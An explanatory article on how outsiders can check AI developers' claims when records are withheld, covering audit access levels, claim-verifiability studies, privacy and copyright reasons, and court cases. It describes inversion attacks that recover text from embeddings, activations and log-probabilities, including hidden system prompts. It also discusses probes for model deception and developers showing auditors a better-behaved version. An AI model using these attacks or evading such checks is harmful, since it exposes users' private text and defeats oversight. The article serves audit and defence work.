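# Checking AI developers' claims when outputs, logs and embeddings are withheld

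## What developers withhold, and which claims depend on it

Companies that develop large AI models publish claims about them. A new model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google usually comes with a system card or model card, which describes the model, the tests its makers ran and the risks they know of. The companies later publish blog posts, research papers and usage statistics. A typical claim gives a score on a test, the rate at which the model refuses harmful requests, or the share of users who seem to be in distress. Regulators, buyers and journalists rely on these figures, often because they have no other evidence.

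Developers mostly keep the records behind their figures inside the company. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) observe in *Don't Trust the Process* that developers commonly justify this by citing trade secrets, privacy and security. Developers also cite copyright. Anyone checking a claim from outside has to know which records exist and which of them the claim depends on.

### From a question to a log entry

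Suppose a tenant types into a chatbot, "My landlord has kept my deposit. What can I do?" The software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. Training arranges these numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so "landlord" ends up much closer to "tenant" than to "violin". The model then passes the embeddings through many layers of arithmetic, and the numbers each layer produces are called activations. Embeddings and activations together are called internal representations, the numbers a model computes between input and output.

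After its last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The logarithms of these probabilities are called log-probabilities. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the reply is complete. A raw output is the full reply before anyone scores, filters or summarises it.

The company's servers then store the question and the reply in the interaction logs, along with the time, the account and the model version. Later the company may compute one embedding for the whole conversation and use it to group the conversation with others about housing.

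To test a model, a developer runs hundreds or thousands of questions, grades each reply and publishes one percentage. In at least one area of the field, developers do not release the item-level results (the output and score for each question), even though test questions seldom contain anything private about a user. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), a study of claims about language models that engineers have shrunk to make them cheaper to run, found that none of 16 eligible sources had released item-level outputs matched to the task. Those sources are not the big laboratories' system cards, so the finding is only weak evidence about those cards.

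### Ways of checking, and kinds of access

Reproduction means that an outsider repeats the developer's own test to see whether it gives the reported result. In independent validation, the outsider gathers evidence from data or tests that the developer does not control, for instance by writing new questions or asking users to share their own conversations. An audit is a structured examination of a system or a claim by someone other than its developer. It may include reproduction and independent validation, as well as reading internal documents and interviewing staff.

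*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from several dozen researchers, separates verification (checking whether a specific claim is true) from evaluation (measuring the properties of a system or company). It reserves the term "frontier AI audit" for outside work that does both with deep access to non-public information. Much of what people now call an AI audit does not meet this definition.

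What an auditor can do depends on access. The usual terms for levels of access come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which adapted them from security testing. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the model a question and read the reply. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as log-probabilities or a selection of activations. White-box access opens the whole model, including its architecture, its weights (the numbers fixed by training) and every activation, so the auditor can also alter the model and see what changes. With what the paper calls de facto white-box access, the auditor can run any process on the model indirectly but cannot copy its weights.

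The same paper also introduces the term "outside-the-box access" for access to the material around the model: training data, logs, code and internal documents. This is separate from access to the model itself, so an auditor can have all the weights without knowing how many tenants asked about deposits last month, or read all the logs without learning anything about the activations.

In practice, an auditor's access depends on their relationship to the company. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026), internal teams usually have white-box access, trusted third parties grey-box access, and regulators one or the other. Academic researchers, civil society groups and ordinary users get black-box access.

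*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum an audit needs, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system being audited. An auditor can also ask a chatbot the same question many times, which isn't possible with a firm's hiring managers. The paper's further claim that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice seems too strong, because the version a company serves to auditors may differ from the one it serves to customers in its filters or hidden instructions, even if the weights are the same. Brundage and colleagues list confirming that the two versions match as a separate task that needs more than black-box access. How much each further degree of access adds has to be determined by experiment, and *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) addresses that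 question.

### Splitting a claim into parts

Most published claims combine several assertions, and different records are relevant to each. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), suggests that readers start separating them by asking what exactly the company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. The brief also distinguishes criteria, such as arithmetic accuracy, which can be measured directly, from constructs, such as intelligence, which cannot. A good score on sums supports the claim that a model can serve as a calculator, but it does very little to support the claim that the model is intelligent, however many records the company releases.

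For the parts that do match a test, there is a further question: which record would show that this part is true?

Checking a claim that a model refuses 99% of harmful requests requires several kinds of records. The first is the list of test prompts, because the figure means little if they were all crude. A person, or more likely another model, decided which replies counted as refusals, and may have counted a reply that opens with an apology and then gives the instructions anyway. Only comparing the raw outputs with their labels would expose such errors. The company's run records would show which model version and settings were tested. Readers will also take the figure to describe what happens when real people ask for harmful things, and the evidence for that is in the interaction logs, not the test outputs.

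The table treats five invented but typical claims the same way. In the table, regurgitation means that a model outputs long passages from its training text, word for word or nearly so. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect something, such as whether the model is lying. They often report its quality as an AUROC, a score for how well a detector separates two classes, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

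| Claim | What has to be true | Records that would show it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The model scores 90% on this benchmark" | The model gave those answers; the grader marked them correctly; the questions were not in the training text | Raw outputs and item-level results; grading code; training data | Black-box to repeat the test; outside-the-box to check the original run |
| "The model refuses 99% of harmful requests" | The requests were harmful and varied; the replies really refused; users meet the same safeguards | Test prompts; raw outputs with their labels; interaction logs | Black-box to repeat the test; outside-the-box for the original run and for real use |
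| "0.1% of weekly users show signs of distress" | The company's definition of distress is sensible; its classifier applies the definition reliably; the count covers all users | Interaction logs; the written definition; the classifier's error rates on conversations that people have read | Outside-the-box |
| "The model does not regurgitate" | No realistic prompt draws out long passages; none appear in ordinary use | Training text to compare with raw outputs; interaction logs | Black-box to find a counterexample; outside-the-box to support the claim |
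| "Internal probes find no deception" | The probe catches deception when it is there; the company ran it on relevant cases | Activations; the probe and its training examples; its AUROC on known deception; raw outputs | White-box, or grey-box that includes activations |

The claims in these rows differ a lot in how much an outsider can check without the developer's help. An outsider with black-box access and a copy of the questions can try to run the benchmark, but can't learn what share of users are in distress by querying the model, because the model has no record of its users.

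The claim that a model does not regurgitate its training data is easier for outsiders to refute than to confirm. A single long passage that matches a published book refutes it, and an outsider with the book and access to the chatbot could find one. But a thousand failed attempts don't rule out that another prompt would work, and the outsider cannot tell which books to try without some knowledge of the training data.

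A claim that a probe found no deception gives a reader almost no information about the model without the probe's AUROC on cases where the model was known to be deceiving, because a probe that doesn't work would also find none. The developer could keep the activations private and still let readers judge the probe by releasing the test cases and the probe's score on each.

### How many published claims can outsiders check?

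Two studies at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tried to count how many developer claims readers can check. In the more direct one, *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers to see whether a reader could validate each claim using only the information released with it. Using a custom six-field rubric for reproducibility, Chaudhury found that 21% of the claims, or about 13, were directly verifiable. The most common failures were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test protocol, and missing access to the context of the evaluation.

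The study is presented as a proof of concept, and its sample is small. If the 61 claims were a random draw from everything developers publish, the 95% interval around 21% would run from roughly 13% to 33%. The true range is probably wider because claims that share a document are not independent. A stricter or looser rubric would also change the figure. The study may also involve a conflict of interest. An Archie Chaudhury speaks for LayerLens, an independent benchmarking company, in an interview by Chitor, *On AI Benchmarking. Q&A with Archie Chaudhury and Ramesh Chitor*. If this is the same person who worked on the study, their employer gains when people distrust developers' own figures. That wouldn't invalidate the result, but it is a reason to have a second team apply the rubric.

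Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* is larger and addresses a slightly different question. It covers 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment, taken from 68 model cards on Hugging Face (a website where developers share models) and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs the same tests on many models. Mahule rated each claim on a three-point scale aligned with the principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Overall, 38.1% of claims were well supported, 20.1% were unsubstantiated, and about 42% fell in between. Safety claims had the worst ratings, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

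Mahule gives an interval of 33.5% to 42.8% for the main figure, calculated by bootstrapping (resampling the data many times to see how much the result varies). This is almost the same as the interval from treating all 412 claims as independent. Because model cards tend to follow a template and so resemble one another, both intervals probably understate the uncertainty. Neither accounts for the judgement of whoever did the rating. The low standing of safety claims fits other evidence. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face model cards and found that over 90% covered architecture and evaluation metrics, while about 65% included a safety evaluation, often a superficial one.

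The 21% and 38.1% figures measure different things. Chaudhury asked whether a reader could verify a claim, and Mahule asked how well the document supports it. A claim can have decent support that no outsider can check, so the gap between the figures doesn't show that one group of developers is nearly twice as honest as another.

Of Chaudhury's three failure modes, only missing access is clearly a withholding problem. Ambiguous wording is a drafting problem, and an incomplete protocol could be either, since a company may have left out the prompts and settings on purpose or may not have bothered to include them.

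A third study, *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026), gives the best count of which safety claims outsiders can test. It covers the system cards of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The researchers' software extracted 178 candidate statements from sections on self-harm, violence and bias. Three of the researchers then judged each statement independently, with high agreement, and kept 56 as safety claims. An outsider could test 29 of these by sending prompts and reading the answers. Of the other 27, 18 concerned internal behaviour or a testing process that no user can observe, and 6 concerned a component in isolation, such as a filter or a system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model). The researchers could think of no prompt that would objectively confirm or contradict the remaining 3.

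The researchers attributed 24 of the 27 untestable claims (89%) to lack of access and the other three (11%) to wording that allows no objective test. The true share for wording is probably higher, because they checked for unobservable behaviour first and so classed any claim that was both unobservable and vague as unobservable. They had also discarded 122 statements as not being claims, which would have excluded some of the vaguest sentences in a system card.

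The 29 testable claims deserve some suspicion too, because any claim with a measurable rate counted as testable. If a company reports a 99% refusal rate on private prompts, an outsider using different prompts measures a different rate, and neither can show that the other is wrong.

Taken together, the studies suggest that lack of access accounts for most of the claims in frontier system cards that outsiders cannot test at all. Loose wording and missing protocol details probably prevent proper tests of many other claims. This second problem must matter more for the models on Hugging Face, since anyone can download most of them and rerun the tests. Privacy does not justify loose wording or missing protocol details, because a developer can fix both without releasing any user's conversations.

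How developers draft their claims seems to affect whether outsiders can test them. For harmful and violent content, outsiders could test 5 of 6 claims about Claude Opus 4.8 and 9 of 25 about GPT-5.5. The comparison covers few claims and only one pair of documents, but both companies were writing about the same kind of risk.

### A grade for claims

*Evaluation Cards*, a project whose monitoring tool covers 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, found systematic gaps in how people report evaluations. A guide for policymakers from Evaluation Cards advises readers to treat a company's safety score as "a claim, not an audited fact". That is sound as a default, but claims differ in how far anyone has got beyond the default, and a simple grade helps to keep track:

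1. Reproduced. Someone outside the company repeated the developer's own test and got the reported result, allowing for chance.
2. Supported by independent data. Outsiders used tests or records that the developer does not control, and what they found agrees with the claim.
3. Seen by outsiders on the developer's terms. An outside party examined the system or its records, but the company decided what they saw, how long they had or what they could publish.
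4. Asserted only. Nobody outside has examined the claim, or nobody has said so.

Each part of a claim gets its own grade before the whole claim does. If outsiders have reproduced a model's refusal rate on the test prompts but no one has seen how it treats real users, the first part is graded "reproduced" and the second "asserted only". A statement that depends on both gets the lower grade. If an outside check contradicts a claim, the contradiction is recorded as the result.

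The grades rank claims by how much a reader has to rely on the developer's word for the reported figure. A claim with a high grade can still be false, because reproduction shows only that a test gives the same result twice, and a bad test can do that too. Independent data can be better evidence than a faithful rerun of a poor benchmark.

Brundage and colleagues have proposed a similar scheme for whole audits, with four "AI Assurance Levels" that link the confidence an audit can provide to the access the auditor has. At the first level, an auditor has weeks, black-box access to several versions of a model, extras such as log-probabilities, and limited internal information. This audit can find dangerous abilities that appear under standard tests, but it cannot detect intentional concealment, and the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. At the second level, the auditor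 has months, grey-box access, samples of testing logs, unredacted safety documents and staff interviews. The auditor reruns a sample of the company's internal evaluations, which can expose cherry-picked results, but still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone.

The third level requires white-box access and years of continuous monitoring, and could catch most concealment. The fourth adds tamper-evident logs and hardware checks to hold up against a company determined to cheat. Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that neither was yet feasible. They estimated that a first-level audit would cost very roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and a second-level audit $1 million or more.

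A first-level audit usually leaves a claim at the third step of the four-step grade, seen by outsiders on the developer's terms. A second-level audit can raise some claims to "reproduced", but only those in the auditor's sample.

### Audit cards

The third step includes both an auditor with two weeks and a list of approved prompts and one with six months, access to activations and freedom to choose the tests. To tell them apart, a reader needs to know the terms of access. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides a form for setting these out, drawn up from 25 earlier papers on AI evaluation and refined in interviews with practitioners.

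An audit card has six headings: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the parties protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. The auditors should justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limitations. The checklist under these headings covers whether access was black-, grey- or white-box, whether the company put any part of the system off limits, how much time and computing power the auditors had, who paid them, and what non-disclosure agreements they signed. It also covers what changes to the system would make the findings obsolete and what the public version leaves out. A company can still redact a sensitive answer, but readers can then see where information is missing.

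Few reports contain this information. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier models from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside bodies such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. On a scale from 0 to 2, the reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the evaluators tested, 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for integrity. Seven specified the auditors' access or resources. Three covered the selection of auditors, conflicts of interest or contracts, but mostly in describing the people hired as a human comparison group. None stated when its findings would expire.

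The scores measure how thoroughly a report describes the work, so a poor audit could still score well if its card were frank. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that filling in a card doesn't prove the entries are accurate, and they point to other fields, where formal scrutiny and occasional lawsuits keep disclosures honest. In AI, little yet compels anyone to fill in a card. Of the 21 regulations, standards and company policies they examined, only the EU's AI Act, read together with its accompanying draft code of practice, and the International AI Safety Report called for reports to state what access the auditors had.

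## Judging whether privacy or copyright justifies withholding

Companies that withhold records usually give a reason, but a reason that justifies withholding one record may not justify withholding another. When the New York Times demanded 20 million ChatGPT conversations for its lawsuit, OpenAI objected that they were highly personal and came from people with no connection to the case. That is a serious objection to publishing conversations, but it doesn't apply to ChatGPT's answers to a public maths test.

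Three questions help to tell whether a reason holds for a particular record:

1. Whom would the release harm?
2. How likely is that harm?
3. Would a narrower release avoid it?

A company can limit a release by including fewer records, removing details or sharing it with fewer people. Showing 500 conversations to two auditors under a confidentiality agreement carries far less risk than publishing them on a website. So even if a company shows that publication would do harm, it still has to justify refusing all outside access.

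Asking who would be harmed also separates reasons that developers tend to cite together. Privacy protects users and the people they write about, copyright protects the writers and publishers whose text appears in a record, and trade secrecy protects the developer. A developer can't waive a user's privacy or a publisher's copyright, but it can generally share its own trade secrets under contract terms it chooses. If a company says it "cannot" release something because of trade secrecy, it has usually decided not to. That decision may be fair, since a competitor could profit from the release, but the company has to defend it on its merits and not as a way of protecting users.

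### Test outputs and interaction logs

Privacy does not justify withholding the raw outputs of most benchmarks, because researchers wrote the questions or took them from exams, so the outputs contain nothing about any user. If a company builds a test from real users' prompts, it can withhold those items and release the rest. A test of dangerous requests may also produce replies that would work as instructions for a weapon. That is a safety reason for withholding, and the company can mostly address it by redacting the instructions and publishing the labels.

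Privacy claims about interaction logs are much harder to judge. When Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 US ChatGPT users, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher share than for email or social media posts. Nearly half had discussed health topics with a chatbot, and over a third had discussed their finances.

The usual proposal is de-identification, which means removing or masking details that could show whom a record is about. Deleting names, addresses and phone numbers often isn't enough. Suppose the tenant with the missing deposit writes more than one line, mentioning that she is a nurse, that her twins start school in September, and that her former landlord in a particular town has kept £1,150. The company deletes her name and the landlord's name and publishes the rest.

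Suppose, using invented figures, that the town has 40,000 adults. If one in 50 is a nurse, 800 people remain. If one in five of those rents from a private landlord, 160 remain. If one in 2,500 of those has twins of that age, we would expect 0.06 people to fit all three descriptions. We know that the writer exists, so she is almost certainly the only person who fits. Multiplying the figures assumes that the traits are independent, and they aren't quite, because working nurses are more likely than other adults to have small children. But even if the true expected number were ten times higher, it would still be below one.

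A stranger might identify her through a hospital's staff page and a photo of the twins' first day at school. Her landlord can identify her just from the mention of the £1,150 he kept. He can then read the rest of the conversation, including her explanation that depression made her miss two rent payments. If the company left an account number on each record so that researchers could follow users over time, he can read her other conversations too.

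Automatic filters are of limited help. OpenAI runs a model called Privacy Filter over conversations before its human reviewers see them. Constantin (2026) points out in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that OpenAI warns on the filter's page that it can miss uncommon identifiers and can redact too little when context is limited. Even a filter that caught every name would have left in the facts that identified the tenant.

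The company could go further by changing "nurse" to "health worker", deleting the town, dropping the account numbers, or publishing only counts and percentages (an aggregate release). Each of these steps removes information that a checker may need. For example, to find out whether a company's classifier recognises distress, someone has to read what people wrote. For that claim, the sensible narrow release is to let outsiders read a random sample under supervision. Privacy is a good reason not to publish the logs, but a much weaker reason to refuse all outside access.

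### How much an embedding reveals

An embedding looks like a safe substitute for text, since it is only a list of numbers. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that it often isn't. Their method, Vec2Text, assumes that an attacker has obtained an embedding and can send text of their own to the model that made it. It works like this:

1. The attacker collects millions of ordinary texts, gets an embedding for each, and trains a language model to turn embeddings back into text.
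2. From the target embedding, this model produces a first guess, which tends to share many words with the original but almost never matches it exactly.
3. The attacker embeds the guess and compares the result with the target.
4. A second trained model takes in the guess, the two embeddings and the difference between them, and writes a corrected guess.
5. The attacker repeats steps 3 and 4, keeping the candidates whose embeddings are closest to the target. If an embedding matches exactly, the text is almost certainly the original.

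Most of the method's accuracy comes from the correction steps. On Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens, roughly two dozen words, the first guess was never exactly right. After 50 rounds of correction, searching over several candidates at once, the method recovered 92% of the passages exactly. Morris and colleagues also tried it on clinical notes in which other researchers had replaced the patients' details with made-up names. It recovered 89% of the full names but only 26% of the notes word for word. The rate of exact recovery therefore understates the privacy risk, because an attacker who gets the name and the general sense usually has what they wanted.

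Longer texts are much harder to recover exactly. For an OpenAI embedding model of the time, exact recovery was 61% for texts of about 32 tokens and 8% for texts averaging 81 tokens, although most of the individual tokens in the longer texts were still right. The rates also depend on the set-up. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), a reproducibility study, reported 94% compared with 92% in the original study, but with a simpler search on the OpenAI model it reported 3.4% compared with the original 14.8%.

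Text can still be recovered from newer commercial embeddings. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, ran the same kind of attack on 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories. Ignoring differences in capitalization and surrounding spaces, they recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts and 24.5% of general ones from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, and 31.6% and 18.5% from Mistral's model. Training the attack on OpenAI's model took about two and a half days on five graphics cards, which a university or small firm could manage.

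The 47.4% could overstate or understate the privacy risk. Many health prompts follow a pattern such as "What are the symptoms of...", which makes them easier to guess, and Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often the attack recovered names or other sensitive details. But they used only five rounds of correction and did not search over several candidates, so a more determined attacker would probably do better.

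How likely an attack is depends on what the attacker has. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) finds that all the published methods it compares need either access to the embedding model or leaked texts paired with their embeddings. These requirements are getting lighter. Zero2Text, a 2026 method, needs no leaked pairs or training, only the ability to query the model. Releasing embeddings of short texts is therefore close to releasing the texts themselves if anyone can query the model that produced them. Using a private embedding model would expose users to less risk, but outside checkers couldn't embed their own text and compare it with the released embeddings.

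Developers can limit what released embeddings reveal by adding random noise to each one. Morris and colleagues found that one level of noise reduced search quality by about 2% and cut the attack's reconstruction score to 13% of its original value. They tested only an attacker who hadn't adapted to the noise, so the result is weak evidence of protection against one who had.

### Activations and log-probabilities

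Activations can reveal even more than embeddings. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in standard language models, different prompts produce different activations at the last token, with probability 1 when training starts from random weights. Billions of comparisons on six models also found no two prompts with the same activations.

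They then built an algorithm that recovers the prompt. In a standard model, the activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that point. Suppose the vocabulary is just a, b and c, and the prompt is "a b". The attacker runs the model on each of the three tokens and finds that only "a" reproduces the activations at the first position. The attacker then tries "a a", "a b" and "a c", and only "a b" matches the activations at the second position. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, recovering a 100-token prompt this way takes at most 5 million tries, while trying every possible prompt would be infeasible.

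The attacker needs the activations at every position in a layer and must be able to run the model up to that layer. Nikolaou and colleagues left open how to recover a prompt efficiently from the last position alone. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that there is only one correct answer, but it is difficult to compute. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) reports attacks for white-box and black-box settings that recovered prompts of up to 4,112 tokens. Its tests included medical dialogues. The attacks still recovered text with a similar meaning even when added noise had badly damaged the model's own answers.

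A company has good reason to treat activations from users' conversations like the conversations themselves. But the privacy reason depends on whose text the model processed. If researchers wrote the test cases for a deception probe, the activations reveal only those test cases, and no user's privacy is at risk. The company's real concern would then be that the activations might help someone reconstruct the model.

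Log-probabilities can leak text as well. Suppose a hidden prompt asks for a polite reminder to a Mr Okafor, and the published part of the reply stops at "Dear Mr". The model gives "Okafor" a probability close to 1 as the next token, which it would not do without the prompt. Anyone who sees the probabilities can therefore learn the unpublished name.

Nazir and Finlayson (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, turned this kind of clue into a general method for reconstructing prompts. They collected the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens over several steps of a reply. These probabilities have a simple structure, so the method can compress them without losing information and use many steps at once. It exactly recovered 2 to 3.5 times as many prompts as earlier methods, and in one case the rate rose from 17% to 60%. It also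 did well at recovering system prompts, which companies normally hide.

When a benchmark's questions are public, the only text at risk is the developer's system prompt, and protecting that is a matter of trade secrecy or security. The developer could release only the log-probabilities of the four possible answers to each multiple-choice question. These would show how confident the model was and give an attacker very little to reconstruct anything from.

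### Where copyright comes in

Copyrighted text can appear in model outputs, test items and extracts from training data. A model may have reproduced part of a book or article. Christakis, in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, cites research showing that strategic prompting can get leading closed models to reproduce thousands of words from their training data. Test items may include a publisher's exam questions or reading passages. Extracts from training data are often copyrighted because developers collect so much of it from websites and books.

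Publishing whole chapters as evidence could reduce the copyright holder's sales, which is a reason to withhold them. But copyright protects the wording of a text, not facts about it, so it doesn't justify withholding most of what a checker wants. A developer can publish the score for each question, the number of words in the longest copied passage, or a list of the sources involved without reproducing the text. Publishing short extracts is also often lawful, though how short they must be depends on the country and the purpose.

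Where the wording matters, a developer can publish hashes. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same code, and nobody can recover a long passage from its code. To let others check for copying, the developer could hash every run of 50 consecutive words in its model's outputs and publish the codes in order. A newspaper with a 1,000-word article would calculate the 951 codes for its own text and look for matches. If 300 codes in a row matched, the newspaper would know that the model had copied 349 consecutive words, without seeing any other output.

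This method may miss a light paraphrase, because changing one word can change up to 50 codes. The newspaper also has to trust that the developer hashed all the outputs. Hashing is a poor way to protect short personal details such as email addresses, because anyone can hash a list of likely addresses and see which ones match.

If hashes and extracts aren't enough, the developer can let an auditor read the material on its premises without taking copies. The right kind of access depends on the claim being checked. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) note in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that a tool for asking whether a dataset contains a given item could help to identify copyright violations, but wouldn't be enough to find harmful content the searcher doesn't already know about.

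Developers may also keep training data secret because secrecy helps protect them from copyright liability. In that case, the copyright holder might want the release more than anyone, and it would hurt the developer. Readers have reason to be suspicious when a company cites copyright to withhold records from the copyright holders themselves.

### When the auditor has secrets too

Bucknall and colleagues' main argument concerns a different problem, which is that an evaluation can fail because the developer learns the auditor's secrets. Discussions of access usually focus on secrets that the developer holds and the auditor wants.

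They define the problem with two sets: P_M is the information that the developer (M) wants to keep from the evaluator (E), and R_E is the information that the evaluator needs from the developer. If the sets overlap (P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅), there is a privacy problem. If the developer also needs information that the evaluator wants to keep private (P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅), the problem is mutual.

An auditor who wants to test a closed model with unpublished questions about hacking has to send them through the developer's servers, which can record them. The developer may have a fair reason to look at them, such as checking for misuse. But if the questions later end up in its training data, the next model may score well because it was trained on them. Bucknall and colleagues say this worry helps explain why OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the "semi-private" questions of the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, and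 not on the set that its organisers hold back completely. The auditor's questions might also be dangerous in themselves.

The paper concludes that protecting both sides is essential for effective evaluation and that current methods do it badly, especially for the evaluator. The criticism of current methods seems right, but protecting the evaluator is not always essential. An auditor who writes new questions for each audit and publishes them afterwards loses little when the developer sees them. Protection matters mainly when the questions are dangerous or the auditor wants to reuse them. Keeping questions secret also prevents readers from rerunning the test.

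"Privacy" in this paper mostly means the developer's confidentiality rather than the privacy of users. The paper lists seven kinds of information that a developer may want to withhold: the model's weights, its architecture, the training methods, the training data, the exact version, how the system generates answers, and the details of its safeguards. Only the training data raises questions of personal privacy or copyright. The rest are commercial secrets or security matters, and a confidentiality agreement or secure access to the model can address many of them without any need for de-identification.

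A developer may need to release very little, for instance, to let auditors check that they get the same version of a model as customers. Companies may prefer to be vague about versions. One incentive, Bucknall and colleagues point out, is that they could show evaluators a better-behaved version. A developer could give each version an arbitrary ID that reveals nothing about how the model works. Trade secrecy is hardly a reason to withhold such an ID, though the auditor still needs a way to confirm that it is genuine.

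### Do companies apply the privacy reason consistently?

One way to test a company's reason for refusing access is to check who it already lets see the records. In September 2026, Cox reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, based on leaked documents, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. Some of the prompts contained sensitive personal information. The contractors don't see usernames, but Constantin adds that they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes shows earlier uses of the chatbot and where the person may live. Details like these can be enough to identify someone, as the example of the tenant shows.

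OpenAI told Cox that it tries to remove personal information before reviewers see a prompt, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. Constantin reports that the company did not answer when asked where it tells users that people may read their chats, but pointed to a help page after the story came out. Anthropic said it also uses human review for users who have switched the setting on, and that it removes account identifiers first. Google tells Gemini users that humans review some saved chats.

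Christakis compared the policies of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek and found that all five companies keep the ability to have people read consumer conversations for safety, quality, abuse enforcement or support. Meta also has contractors read conversations. It told Fortune (2025) that it limits the personal information they see, but allows them to see some on projects that personalise its AI. Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action over outside review, alleging that OpenAI misled them about how private their chats were, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

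Project Lily undermines the idea that no outsider can ever see the conversations. If hundreds of contractors can read filtered prompts under contract, it's hard to see why a few auditors couldn't read a sample on the same terms. Publishing the logs could still do harm, and OpenAI's admission that details slip through its filter is an argument against it.

A company could reply that its contractors follow its instructions to improve the product, while an auditor would use the data for a purpose users were never told about. This difference matters legally, at least in Europe. Constantin reports that the EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that a company must tell people who will receive their data before sharing it, even if the recipient couldn't identify anyone. A company can plan for this by telling users in advance that independent auditors may read a small sample of chats.

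Two studies of web tracking examine less deliberate sharing. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 popular chatbots and recorded what their web pages sent to other companies. Seventeen shared information with at least one third party. Fifteen sent the conversation's address or ID, and three (Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn) sent readable text from the conversation to Microsoft Clarity, a service that lets website owners replay what visitors did.

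The figure of 17 out of 20 is easy to misread because a conversation ID doesn't contain any of the conversation, and none of the three services that sent readable text belongs to the large developers whose system cards people want to check. Gemini and Meta AI contacted no third parties, though both belong to companies with large advertising businesses of their own. Jazlan and colleagues found no exposure of content or identity to third parties in the private modes that some chatbots offer.

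A larger study, *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, forthcoming 2027), tested 42 chatbots in May 2026, including some for health, education and legal advice. It used several interactions instead of one because many chatbots title a conversation only after the first reply. Twenty-one chatbots sent these titles to trackers, and nine sent the user's exact words.

Trackers can often connect this text to a person. A tracking script on the sign-up page collects the user's email address, and the same company's script later reads a title such as "Dentist recommendations". If the scripts send both with the same cookie, the company can link them. Bekos and colleagues found that for eight of the 13 general-purpose chatbots that leaked titles or prompts, a single company received both the conversation and the email address. For six of the eight, they saw something that directly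 linked the two.

ChatGPT also leaked titles, but the email address and the title went to different companies. OpenAI and xAI, the maker of Grok, removed the trackers from their sites during the study, and the researchers notified the other companies. Manus, Kimi, QuillBot and SciSpace passed the findings to their teams, Genspark and ChatOn acknowledged the message, and TheLawGPT fixed its tracker. The researchers ran the tests from one location in the United States with tracking consent switched on, so these leaks may be less common for users elsewhere.

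These leaks look more careless than deliberate. The trackers read page titles because titles are harmless on ordinary websites, and chatbot companies seem to have installed them without considering what their own page titles contain. The leaks suggest that the companies protect privacy less well than they claim, but users' privacy is still just as valid a reason for withholding logs.

A US court has considered whether privacy justified withholding one set of ChatGPT conversations. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI, which had banned one of her ChatGPT accounts in 2025 without alerting the police. OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the court to keep her chat logs sealed. On 3 December, US district judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused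 and ordered most of the logs released on 8 December, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

OpenAI had relied on British Columbia's privacy law, the ongoing police investigation and the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications. Corley found that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. Neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. She called the reference to privacy law vague and noted that no person or body in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest, though the motions had been pending for a month or more. The press had already made many of the chats public.

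The judge did accept a narrower form of secrecy, keeping conversations with tactical advice or guidance on making weapons out of the release while the two sides work out a proposal for sealing them. She refused the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content because how ChatGPT answered someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems is central to the case.

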